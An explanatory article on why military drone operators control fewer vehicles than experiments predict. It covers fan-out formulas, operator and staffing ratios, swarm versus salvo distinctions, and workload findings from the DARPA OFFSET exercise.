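# Why military drone operators control fewer vehicles than experiments predict

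## What the experiments and the armed forces each count

Military drones are vehicles with no crew on board. Most are aircraft, but some are ground robots or boats. People operate them from a distance, and armed forces care how many operators they need because operators are expensive to train and often scarce. Early systems needed one or more operators for each vehicle. Since the early 2000s, engineers and psychologists have tried to enable one person to look after several vehicles while software does most of the steering.

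Experiments have largely succeeded in putting one person in charge of many vehicles. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared the simulations run up to then and found that one person had effectively handled at most 12 vehicles, which were Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that can be retargeted in flight. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe a November 2021 field exercise in which a single commander was in charge of more than 100 small aircraft and ground robots.

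Armed forces mostly assign far fewer vehicles to each person. The Predator, the best-known American armed drone of the 2000s, needed a crew of two. Its larger successor, the Reaper, does too. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*, current as of January 2025, lists a pilot and a sensor operator for each aircraft. Some Ukrainian units assign more aircraft to each pilot. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that one unit uses a single pilot for a raid by five bomber drones. Still, a hundred robots per person is 200 times the half an aircraft per person of a two-person crew. Some of that gap may arise because the two figures count different things.

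### Vehicles per operator, people per vehicle

The operator ratio is the number of vehicles in action at one moment divided by the number of people at the controls. For a Reaper it is one half. The staffing ratio is the number of people needed to keep the vehicles in action, including relief shifts, maintainers, communications staff and analysts, divided by the number of vehicles kept in action. A force that wants to use fewer people therefore wants a high operator ratio and a low staffing ratio.

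A hypothetical unit keeps four drones in the air day and night. One operator at a time watches all four, so the operator ratio is four drones per operator. Staffing that position around the clock takes five operators, allowing for leave and training. Another 15 people launch and repair the drones, run the radio links and study the video. The same unit therefore has 20 people for four drones, a staffing ratio of five people per drone.

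A simple formula connects the two. Let R be the operator ratio, k the number of operators it takes to keep one seat filled, and s the number of other staff per drone. Then:

staffing ratio = k/R + s

In the example k is 5 and s is 15/4, or 3.75, which gives 1.25 + 3.75 = 5 people per drone. If each operator could manage only two drones, the total would be 2.5 + 3.75 = 6.25. Doubling the operator ratio from two to four saves a fifth of the staff. Even if each operator could manage a thousand drones, the unit would still need almost four people per drone. The formula shows why a large increase in the number of drones per operator can have only a small effect on total staff. It assumes that the other staff grow in proportion to the number of drones, which may not hold if, say, software also takes over part of the analysts' work.

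The US Air Force uses "crew ratio" to mean the optimum number of pilots for a unit, which differs from both ratios above. *Air Force*, a 2014 audit by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, found that the service had set this number for some drone units in 2008 without accounting for all the tasks those units perform. Air Force officials told the auditors that the number was too low as a result.

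### What an experiment measures

Experimenters usually report fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control effectively at once, as measured or predicted in an experiment. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, use the term for identical robots. *Teams*, part of an online survey of research on human-robot interaction, describes fan-out as an upper bound for robots that work independently. Fan-out is a capacity, whereas the operator ratio is what a unit actually does, so a crew with a fan-out of four may fly one drone at a time, for good or bad reasons.

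The period counted also differs. Participants in Crandall and Cummings's own experiment ran their simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The Air Force plans in "combat lines", which GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) defines as a near-continuous 24-hour presence over a region, including the flights there and back. A separate crew near the operating area handles take-off and landing. The experiment had no equivalent of that crew or of the night shift.

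In nearly all the research, "control" means supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and handles exceptions while automation does the steering. Cummings and colleagues divide the work of operating a drone into three nested loops. The innermost is motion control, which keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which includes following a route, arriving on time and staying clear of threats. The outermost is mission and payload management, which includes watching the sensors and deciding how to respond to what they show. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so an operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for anything else.

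Every simulation in their comparison automated the innermost loop. In one, the operator had to navigate and manage the payload without automated help, and could control only one aircraft. The two highest drone figures, 8 and 12, came from simulations in which software did all the navigating and the operator only set high-level goals. Cummings and colleagues doubted that such results could be compared directly, since the studies disagreed on "what constitutes control". They rated each study afterwards on a common scale of automation, but called the ratings approximate. The ratings show a plausible trend of more vehicles with more automation, but they don't establish a single limit on how many vehicles a person can control.

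*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) shows how much the number of drones one person can handle depends on the task. In a simulated control room, five experienced military operators monitored the health of several drones, checking such things as engine readings and communications. With a paper checklist and one aircraft on the screen at a time, checking a single drone took five minutes, and operators responsible for five said they could not imagine coping with a sixth. The researchers then put all the readings on the screen together and flagged abnormal values, after which the check took two minutes, even with ten drones. After further changes of this sort, the researchers concluded that one person could efficiently supervise up to 15 aircraft, compared with three when the job was to manage missions and payloads.

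"Supervise" in that study means health monitoring alone, a much narrower task than supervisory control as a whole, so the 15 doesn't measure how many drones one soldier can fight with. The first part of the study also makes it hard to treat fan-out as a property of people, because a better display at least doubled the number of aircraft the same operators could watch.

### Group control, swarm and salvo

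The same operator ratio can describe different arrangements among the drones. Under group control, one operator directs several drones through one interface, whether or not the drones coordinate with each other. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes such a system for carrying supplies to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software works out routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

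For most of such a flight, the operator ratio equals the size of the group. In the last minutes, the operator flies one drone by hand and can't attend to the others. An average over the whole mission would hide this change. The ministry gives no ratio. It reports that one of the first battalions to use the system doubled its deliveries within a month. A supply officer would want to know that, but it is little help in working out how many people the deliveries took.

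A swarm is a group of vehicles that share information and redistribute tasks among themselves with limited human direction. In a salvo, many drones launch together and fly assigned routes without coordinating in flight. In *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article for the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, Artem Veselov complains that people use "swarm" for both. Russia's raids with Shahed attack drones involve hundreds of aircraft, but Veselov finds no public evidence that the drones reassign targets after losses or reorganise an attack according to what they detect. He also describes an intermediate case, in which drones follow synchronised plans without communicating. All the coordination takes place before launch, though the drones may look like a swarm to someone on the ground.

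The operator ratio is undefined for a salvo of drones that fly pre-programmed routes and that nobody can redirect. If 100 such drones are launched, the number of people at the controls is zero, and 100 cannot be divided by zero. Counting the launch team instead, perhaps ten people, gives 10 drones per person, but that figure measures how fast a team can launch drones, not how many a person can direct.

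The staffing ratio can still be used if the period is chosen carefully. It divides the number of route planners, mechanics and launch crew by the number of drones they send out in a night or a month. Planning can make up a large share of the staffing. Veselov reports that Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of 1 June 2025 on Russian bomber bases, used 117 small drones and took eighteen months to prepare, so a count that began on the morning of the attack would miss most of the work.

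The Tomahawk simulation is close to this boundary. Its missiles flew one way at high speed, and Cummings and colleagues attribute the high number partly to the lack of time and fuel for anything beyond general direction. The operator still had decisions to make, so 12 is a real fan-out. But a Tomahawk needs little from its operator after launch, so the figure applies poorly to an aircraft that circles a town for hours while somebody studies the video.

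### Whether the ratio is the right question

Some researchers doubted early on that one operator should control several aircraft. In *Provocation*, a short opinion piece, Hancock, Mouloua and colleagues (2007) observed that designers were aiming for four aircraft per operator in the near term and perhaps hundreds eventually, while the systems then in service needed a whole team to launch, direct, recover and maintain even one. They preferred one aircraft per operator, and argued that adding more would give operators conflicting sensory information, overload their decision-making and lead them to confuse one response with another. Porat and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the 2007 piece, later distinguished between what design can do and what it should do. They argued that a force should not be built around operators managing several aircraft just because people are adaptable enough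 to do so in a demonstration.

The human-factors researcher John Senders disagreed, in a reply that Porat and colleagues quote. He pointed out that Henry Birmingham had shown decades earlier that one person could control two difficult systems at once if the displays gave enough help, and he said that even modestly intelligent design would let an operator monitor several drones. But Senders agreed that the ratio could mislead. He argued that the individual operator is the right thing to study only when the operator is the bottleneck, and wrote that the question of the ratio "becomes irrelevant" if one looks at the team as a flexible whole.

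The later evidence on overload does not fully support either side. It puts the number of aircraft per operator at fifteen for health monitoring, which is far more than one, and at three for missions and payloads, which is far fewer than hundreds. Porat and colleagues also compared single operators with teams handling the same number of vehicles. The teams generally did better, except where tasks were alike or the areas of interest overlapped. The researchers stopped treating the ratio as a target and came to see it as a result of how a force distributes its work. *Teams* reports a similar proposal to fix the number of robots and ask how many people it takes to manage them well.

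That is the better question for anyone designing a unit, but the gap remains. Research programmes have promised more vehicles per operator, and armed forces have planned on that basis, so it is still reasonable to ask why most of those forces have seen so little increase.

### Four kinds of explanation

The gap may be largely an artefact of the experiments and the armed forces counting different things. During the hundred-robot exercise, for instance, other members of the team swapped batteries and stood in the field as safety spotters. Counting everybody on both sides over the same period would test this explanation. If it is right, an experimental team and a military unit should need similar numbers of people to keep the same number of similar vehicles going.

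The experiments may also overstate capacity. All the results that Cummings and colleagues compared came from simulators, and the figure of eight vehicles assumed munitions that could detect targets and divide the work among themselves, which no munition in service at the time could do. A good test would have ordinary crews control the predicted number of real vehicles for full shifts on a training range. If they failed with no enemy present, the prediction was too high.

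Another possibility is that operators do have the capacity found in experiments, but war reduces it. Jamming cuts links, and several drones may need attention in the same minute. If this explanation is right, a crew that manages four drones on the range should manage fewer with the same equipment at the front, and the number should rise again in a sector where jamming is weak.

Finally, rules or institutions may keep crews from controlling as many vehicles as they could handle even in combat. Cummings and colleagues complained in 2007 that some organisations still insisted that a human "fly" the vehicle, although every drone then had the technology to fly itself. They called this more a cultural problem than a technological one. Evidence for this explanation would include a ratio of vehicles to operators that rises when a regulation changes but the equipment does not, or two forces that fly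 the same drone under different rules and crew it differently.

Some cases will be hard to classify. Strike authorisation, the checks and approvals required before a weapon is used on a target, is a set of rules, but it also takes up an operator's attention at the busiest point of a mission. A record of what operators do during those minutes would help to classify it. Making sure that the figure on the screen is a combatant is work that would remain under almost any rules. But if the operator has finished that work and is waiting for a superior to answer, while the rules bar anyone in that role from controlling three other drones, the institution is preventing the operator from using spare capacity.

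## How fan-out is predicted and what the prediction leaves out

Testing how many vehicles one person can control takes a long time, because researchers have to repeat the same task with two vehicles, then three, then four, each time with enough people to average out differences in skill. Many therefore predict this number, called fan-out, from a few measured durations. If their formulas overestimate fan-out, that error explains some of the gap between experiments and military practice.

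### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to the vehicle to bring it back to that level. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive fan-out by asking how many interactions fit into one neglect time. Suppose a robot can run alone for three minutes and then needs one minute of attention. While it runs, the operator has time to spend a minute on each of three other robots. The operator can therefore manage four robots, the original one and the other three. In general:

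fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) by dividing one by the share of an operator's time that a robot takes up. The robot in the example takes one minute in every four, so the share is a quarter and fan-out is four. A car takes up nearly all of its driver's attention, so the share is close to one and nobody can drive two cars at once.

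The formula's weakness is that an operator with the predicted number of vehicles is busy every minute. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If each drone takes up a tenth of an operator's time, the formula gives ten drones, but a 70% limit allows only seven.

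The result also depends on what the researcher counts as acceptable performance. In one of the experiments by Crandall and colleagues, simulated robots that followed a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds without attention. A researcher who required 50% would record a neglect time of less than 30 seconds, while one who required 30% would record a longer time and so report a higher fan-out for the same robots and people. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, although the team may then get less done.

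### Races through a simulated maze

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without any users. They put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use. Videotapes showed that users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots before they got stuck. Users also doubted that robots could get around small obstacles, so they gave the robots short, safe moves.

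Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Olsen and Wood's formula differs from the earlier one only in how it treats the time an operator spends giving instructions. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, so its activity time is neglect time plus interaction time, and both formulas give the same answer. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so its activity time equals its neglect time, and Olsen and Wood's formula gives one vehicle fewer. That difference is minor for a team of ten vehicles but important when choosing between one vehicle and two.

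To test the formula, Olsen and Wood asked people to find ten targets in a maze that was revealed only as robots explored it. Simple robots drove straight towards a goal and stopped at the first obstacle. Bouncing robots bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer. Planning robots could detect obstacles within a certain distance and plan a way round them. Users directed all three types by dragging a marker to the robot's destination. The first participants, who received a flat payment, often made little effort, so the researchers organised races with cash prizes. Eight people competed at identical workstations, each with 18 robots available. Fan-out was the average number of robots a person kept active.

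| Robot type | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Better software raised fan-out in both mazes, but the planning robots' fan-out was almost half lower in the denser maze than in the more open one. It also fell, from 5.11 to 3.97, when Olsen and Wood lowered the screen resolution so that users had to scroll around the denser maze.

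Fan-out also fell as robots moved faster, because a faster robot reaches its next problem sooner. The speed test included only the two less capable types. When bouncing robots moved five times as fast, their fan-out dropped from 4.44 to 1.62. Simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89 at the highest speed tested, meaning that users couldn't keep even one going all the time.

The races support the formula only indirectly. Olsen and Wood could not time the thinking that makes up most of an interaction, so they calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by fan-out. They then checked whether the result was the same for all three types of robot, as it should be when the controls are the same. In the first two races, the differences were not statistically significant. In the speed test, however, the calculated value for bouncing robots fell by more than a quarter as speed rose and people kept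 fewer robots active. Olsen and Wood attributed the drop to people spending less time checking on robots and remembering what each one was doing when fewer were active. If so, interaction time grows with the size of the team, and a prediction based on interaction time measured with one or two vehicles will be too high.

The simulated robots also never crashed. Olsen and Wood accepted that users would trust real robots less, but argued that this would shorten activity times and leave the formula intact. That defence is reasonable, but shorter activity times mean a lower fan-out, so 9.09 is not a forecast for real robots.

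### Adding wait time

Both formulas assume that a vehicle gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added wait time, which is how long a vehicle that needs attention goes without it. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next, and so has not noticed the problem. Their formula is:

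fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the formula gives 9/1 + 1 = 10 drones with no waiting. If each drone waits an average of two minutes for the operator, the result is 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. The drop is this large because the formula adds wait time to an interaction time of only one minute. Even a one-minute wait would reduce the result to 5.5.

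Cummings and Mitchell studied how long vehicles wait by having 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Participants also answered occasional questions from a simulated superior. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. Nine participants had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service.

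Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. The schedule appeared as a table of times at the lowest level and as a coloured timeline at the next. At the third level, software also marked periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the drones' weapons when the rules of engagement allowed it, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, but it made no recommendations. The operator still had to judge whether each attack was appropriate and make sure that the drones reached the right targets on time.

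Accounting for wait time lowered predicted capacity in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation, with the smallest reduction under the 30-second veto. Lost awareness, when participants had not noticed that a drone needed them, made up 63% of all wait time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, far more than queueing did. The software's recommendations seem to have made this worse, because people who received them became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed help.

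The percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small sample limits how far the results generalise. Their measure of lost awareness was also indirect. They recorded it when a drone needed attention and the participant was not doing any task, so someone silently working out what to do might have counted as unaware. The number of replanning events had a clear effect on this kind of waiting, but the level of automation had no statistically significant effect overall. Cummings and Mitchell say their formula gives an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not an exact prediction.

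Wait time on this scale would explain why a force that expected each operator to control ten drones found they could manage three or four at most, but not the Reaper's ratio of drones to operators. A 67% reduction from ten still leaves 3.3 drones per operator, more than six times the Reaper's ratio.

### What happened when people controlled more vehicles

Crandall and Cummings (2008) tested these formulas directly in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, using data from their 2007 experiment. In eight-minute sessions, 12 people sent teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for studying video. Any robot still in the maze when time ran out was lost. The number of objects collected stopped rising at about six robots, and losses increased noticeably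 between four and six. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the real fan-out was between four and six.

None of the formulas predicted fan-out consistently. The one based on neglect time gave about 4.3 with measurements from eight-robot teams, but less than 2.5 with measurements from two-robot teams, because neglect time depended on team size. It averaged 22 seconds with two robots and 52 seconds with eight. People with only two robots kept changing the robots' routes, whereas people with eight left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. Interaction time fell slightly as the team grew, from 18 seconds to 16. Testing a small team can therefore lead an engineer to predict too few vehicles, the opposite of the error that Olsen and Wood's results would suggest.

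The formula with wait time was more consistent, but the upper limit it predicted was too low, at less than half of what people achieved. With the average times that Crandall and Cummings report, it gives 1.6 to 1.8 robots, whichever team size the times come from.

One likely reason is that wait time depends on how many vehicles the operator already has. Suppose the operator in the earlier example has 12 drones instead of ten and attends to them in strict rotation. Each drone flies alone for nine minutes, waits for two and receives attention for one. With those times, the formula gives a fan-out of four, even though the same operator could keep ten drones going with no waiting. The formula in effect counts the same minutes twice, as interaction for one drone and as waiting for another. Wait time from lost awareness causes less of this double counting, because the operator isn't helping another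 drone during that time.

The formulas and the experiment also used different standards. The observed figure of four to six is the point at which adding robots stopped improving the team's score, and by then many of the robots were idle. In the eight-robot teams, each robot spent about half its time waiting for instructions. An idle robot in a maze does little harm as long as somebody fetches it before the end. But a minute's wait may end the mission of a drone that is low on fuel or about to lose sight of a vehicle it is following. A commander who can't accept such waits needs to assign each operator fewer vehicles than the number at which the score levels off.

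People were not good at recognising how many robots they could handle. In a follow-up study of the same task with 64 participants, scores were best with four to six robots and tended to fall with eight. Participants could have left the extra robots outside the maze, but on average they sent in more than six during the first minute. Towards the end they often started more tasks than they could finish, and in the last minute they hurried to get robots out, often too late.

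Crandall and Cummings had more success when they replaced the formulas with a simulation. It used the full spread of measured times instead of averages, and included how people chose which robot to attend to next. Its predictions followed the actual results fairly well, though they were slightly pessimistic and became less accurate when the team was much larger or smaller than the one measured. The researchers then used the simulation to tell 12 new participants which robot to attend to. People who had to follow its advice did no better than people who chose for themselves, because small changes to the test system, which the researchers had not expected to matter, had made a different strategy best. A prediction made with a prototype may go wrong in the same way once engineers modify the prototype.

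### Assumptions behind the formulas

The formulas were designed for vehicles that work independently. Crandall and colleagues define this to mean that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. In their experiment, 24 people each managed three simulated robots that weren't independent, because any of them could collect any goal. In the most complex mazes, teams that relied on turn-by-turn instructions finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had posted robots in different areas and waited for goals to appear nearby, so they could ignore any robot with nothing to do. Links between tasks can also reduce capacity. If two robots have to push the same box, the operator can't leave either of them alone for long. An order to a whole group changes the calculation too, because one interaction then serves many vehicles.

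The basic formula also assumes identical vehicles. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues instead test whether each vehicle's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. The vehicle with the shortest neglect time can therefore limit the size of the whole team. Suppose two drones can fly alone for ten minutes and a third for only two, and each needs a minute of attention. The operator can just manage all three. Adding a fourth drone that needs a minute would leave the two-minute drone waiting, however long the fourth could fly alone.

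Real equipment can change the times that go into the formula. Crandall and colleagues had eight people drive a real robot through a condemned building while playing Tetris as a second task. In simulation, giving the robot a list of waypoints had been clearly better than giving it turn-by-turn instructions. In the building, the robot sometimes misjudged its own position, and turn-by-turn instructions worked better while the operator was paying attention. Performance still held up better with waypoints when the operator neglected the robot. Each person had only one robot, so the study is better evidence on how to measure neglect time than on how many real robots a person could manage.

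Researchers have done less to address session length. Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted half an hour, and none of Olsen and Wood's participants worked with the robots for more than two hours. Neither the formulas nor these experiments account for how attention changes by the eighth hour of a shift.

The enemy in these studies also made few demands on operators. Cummings and Mitchell's participants had to react to threat areas on a map that could move, grow or appear without warning, but nobody was trying to jam the drones' radio links or cause several emergencies at once. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, describe a 2014 model by Breslow and colleagues that comes closer to such conditions, because it includes the time available to solve a vehicle's problem before damage occurs and allows for several vehicles needing help together. An enemy who shortens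 that time would reduce the number of vehicles an operator can safely supervise, even if every interaction took as long as before.

Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski reviewed 35 experiments outside the military in which one person controlled several robots. Few of the experimenters had looked for the point at which an extra robot stops helping. The reviewers cite three studies that estimated this point. Two found it at nine robots, and the third, by Crandall and Cummings, found it at six. Most of the 35 experiments involved ground robots, and many simulated searches for disaster victims, so these figures may not apply to aircraft.

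### From one number to many conditions

Researchers still use the formula, but mostly as a starting point. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used Olsen and Wood's version to choose fleet sizes for a test of a new control system, in which the operator wears a headset that shows a miniature 3D model of the site with the drones moving around it. The simulated task was to inspect buildings. In trials, replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds, and taking over by hand after a satellite-navigation failure or collision warning took about 38 seconds. Launching a recharged drone took five seconds of attention. The researchers weighted these times by how often they expected each event and estimated that a drone would need about 25 seconds of attention every 263 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6.

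The researchers chose the rate of navigation failures, 0.4 per drone in a seven-minute session. If failures were twice as common and nothing else changed, the same calculation would give about 7.7 drones. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound that depends on reliable automation, and they expect communication delays, poor video and greater risk to lower it in real operations.

Six experienced drone pilots then tried the system with five, ten and 15 drones. The researchers paused the simulation several times to ask the pilots about the state of the mission and the drones. On a scale from zero to one, the pilots' average score for awareness of the drones' status fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten, and hardly changed with 15. The number of points each drone inspected fell only slightly, from 39.6 with five drones to 38.2 with ten, and then dropped to 32.1 with 15.

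The pilots' awareness had already suffered at ten drones, but the total number of points inspected kept rising, from about 200 with five drones to 380 with ten and 480 with 15. Each drone inspected fewer points on average when there were 15, but the pilots may not have caused that drop. The site had only 532 points, so 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35 each. Xu and colleagues concluded that five to ten drones was the practical range. That range is tentative because the study had six pilots and seven-minute sessions, and a company that cared only about finishing quickly could use the same data to argue for 15.

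Research funded by NASA goes further and treats the ratio as something to work out for each operation. In 2025 NASA gave Aptima a contract to help develop a method for deciding how many aircraft one person can safely control. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios* (2025) quotes the project's lead scientist, Samantha Emerson, as saying that the ratio "is a function of other factors and how they interact". These factors include the complexity of the aircraft and its mission, the operator's tasks and how often the operator has to intervene. Emerson said that no systematic method yet existed for setting the ratio. She added that companies needed a way to show regulators that a planned operation would be at least as safe as one with a single operator for each aircraft.

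Aptima works with a group of experts from government, industry and universities. Urban Air Mobility News' *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* describes the group's plans and its July 2025 meeting (eVTOLs are electric aircraft that take off vertically). Some members are developing simulations of how and when operators need to intervene, which a company could run thousands of times to look for safety problems before seeking approval from the US aviation regulator. Most of this work concerns civil airspace, but the US Army's Aviation and Missile Center also described the difficulty of managing several systems under jamming and in varied conditions.

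Urban Air Mobility News also reports that, in one set of operations, communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. The fan-out formulas have no separate term for talking to air traffic controllers or other crew members. An operator who spends 30% of the time talking to them has 70% left for the aircraft. If each drone takes up a tenth of the operator's time, the predicted number of drones falls from ten to seven, even if no drone has to wait for attention.

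## One commander and a hundred robots

The fan-out formulas count each vehicle's need for attention separately, so they don't apply when an operator gives one order to a whole group of drones. The exercise with more than 100 robots relied on such group orders.

### Orders to groups

Command complexity describes how quickly an operator's work grows with the number of vehicles. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, compare it to the way computer scientists describe how a program's running time grows with its input. If every vehicle needs separate attention, the work grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, n, which is written O(n). Their examples include an operator who must authenticate each weapon release. If the operator can draw an area on a map and leave the vehicles to divide up the search, the work stays the same however many vehicles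 take part, which is written O(1).

An operator's work can also grow faster than the number of vehicles if the operator has to coordinate them. Keeping every pair of drones from colliding would mean watching 45 pairs with ten drones and 190 with twenty. The fan-out formula covers only the O(n) case, in which work grows in proportion to the number of vehicles.

Most missions combine orders to groups with some individual attention. Suppose an operator sends 100 drones to search a town, and every instruction takes half a minute. Instructing each drone separately would take 50 minutes, and small drones may have to land after 15. If eight orders cover the whole fleet, the operator needs only four minutes. But some drones will get stuck. If one in ten does, and each needs one further instruction, the total rises to nine minutes. In general:

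operator's time = time per instruction × (number of group orders + number of vehicles × share that need individual help)

With 200 drones and the same eight orders, the total is 14 minutes, so doubling the fleet increases the work by just over half. If half of 100 drones get stuck, the total is 29 minutes. Reliability can therefore matter more than fleet size. The number of group orders matters too, and Kolling and colleagues point out that the work increases when the operator has to split a swarm and command the parts separately.

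### The mock town at Fort Campbell

DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research, ran a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) to develop fleets of up to 250 small aircraft and ground robots for urban combat. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a complete system. Adams, Hamell and Walker worked on the Raytheon team. The final exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town of 43 buildings at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

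The Raytheon team had hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) lists the team's whole fleet as 139 aircraft and 44 ground robots, all commercial models costing less than $4,000 each. In many shifts the team added up to 125 simulated vehicles, which the commander directed in the same way as the real ones.

The team wrote a mission plan before each shift. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town, and started each phase of the plan by pressing a virtual button. As information came in, the commander could add orders, called tactics, from a menu. To inspect a building, for example, the commander could select it and let the software choose five nearby drones with suitable cameras, four for the walls and one for the roof. Each drone planned its own route and returned to the launch area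 when it finished. A drone with a low battery could hand its task to a fresh one. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview on the podcast Engineering Out Loud, Adams compares the tactics to the plays that a quarterback picks and adjusts during an American football game.

Northrop Grumman's operator drew orders on a map with a mouse. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner et al., 2023) describes the start of one mission, in which the operator sent out every available vehicle using nine tactics. Three fixed-wing aircraft went first to scan the town. Quadcopters followed a minute later, and ground robots a minute after that. The operator's effort was close to O(1), meaning that it hardly depended on the number of vehicles, although the operator also had to mark no-go areas by hand around trees that were missing from the map.

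### How many robots one person commanded

The best-documented shift took place on 16 November, when visitors came to watch and the Raytheon team wanted every working vehicle out at once. The team placed 91 vehicles in the launch area, and 74 of them set off during the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. Most of the drones returned within 15 minutes because they had finished, run low on power or met a simulated enemy that disabled them. A team member then walked through the launch area and used a Bluetooth device to revive the disabled drones. Others changed the batteries, and the commander sent the fleet out again.

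Adams and colleagues do not report how many vehicles completed their tasks. The figure of 74 includes every vehicle that took part at some point, so the number of vehicles per operator was lower for much of the shift.

After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and Adams and colleagues put the number deployed at 103. At least 12 of these must have been simulated, since the team had only 91 real ones. The next day, one commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks at once, but all of them were simulated and could not get in each other's way. On 18 November the team had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones and deployed 110 of them, but two commanders shared the work. In the shifts with workload measurements, no single commander on this team had 100 real vehicles in the field.

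Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) gives an even higher figure of up to 250 vehicles at once, more than the team's entire real fleet. The better evidence for a figure of 100 or more comes from Northrop Grumman. Taranta and colleagues report that one operator controlled 174 real vehicles at the same exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

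### What overloaded the commanders

Adams and colleagues estimated workload from sensors that recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined the measurements into a score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts with two commanders, 377 of 12,181 readings, or 3.1%, reached that level. Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal readings instead of the total.

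Rain had forced the team to hold four of those shifts in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. Leaving them out lowers the share to 2.9%, so they did not make the result look better. A bigger problem is that the average includes long periods when commanders had little to supervise. On 17 November, for instance, network failures kept all but two of the real vehicles on the ground for the first hour and a half.

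During the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, 16% of readings were in overload. That is a better guide to a busy period, although the visitors probably contributed to the overload. The commander had rated their own stress at the maximum shortly before the start.

Traffic caused much of the early overload. The mission plan sent dozens of drones up together, and they blocked each other's routes. Brown and Adams counted 241 blockages of a minute or less in the first hour, 195 of them shorter than 30 seconds. Commanders normally waited for drones to free themselves, but with visitors watching, this one began moving them manually sooner. Better planning could have prevented some of the traffic. In simulations with 60 drones, Brown and Adams found that launching in two or three waves, 90 seconds apart, generally reduced the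 total time that drones spent blocked. Adding more waves sometimes increased it.

The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when hardly anything was flying. The commander was trying to issue orders while the team restarted the software after a network failure. Later in the same shift, drones began falling in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, and the commander could not start recalling the others until position data returned.

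Commanders also found it hard to choose vehicles individually. In one early shift, the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same tasks. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. An order that should have taken the same effort for any number of drones instead required checking them one at a time. That commander reported feeling "red lined" when this kind of work was continuous. The same commander said "We were flying blind" about giving orders when the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date.

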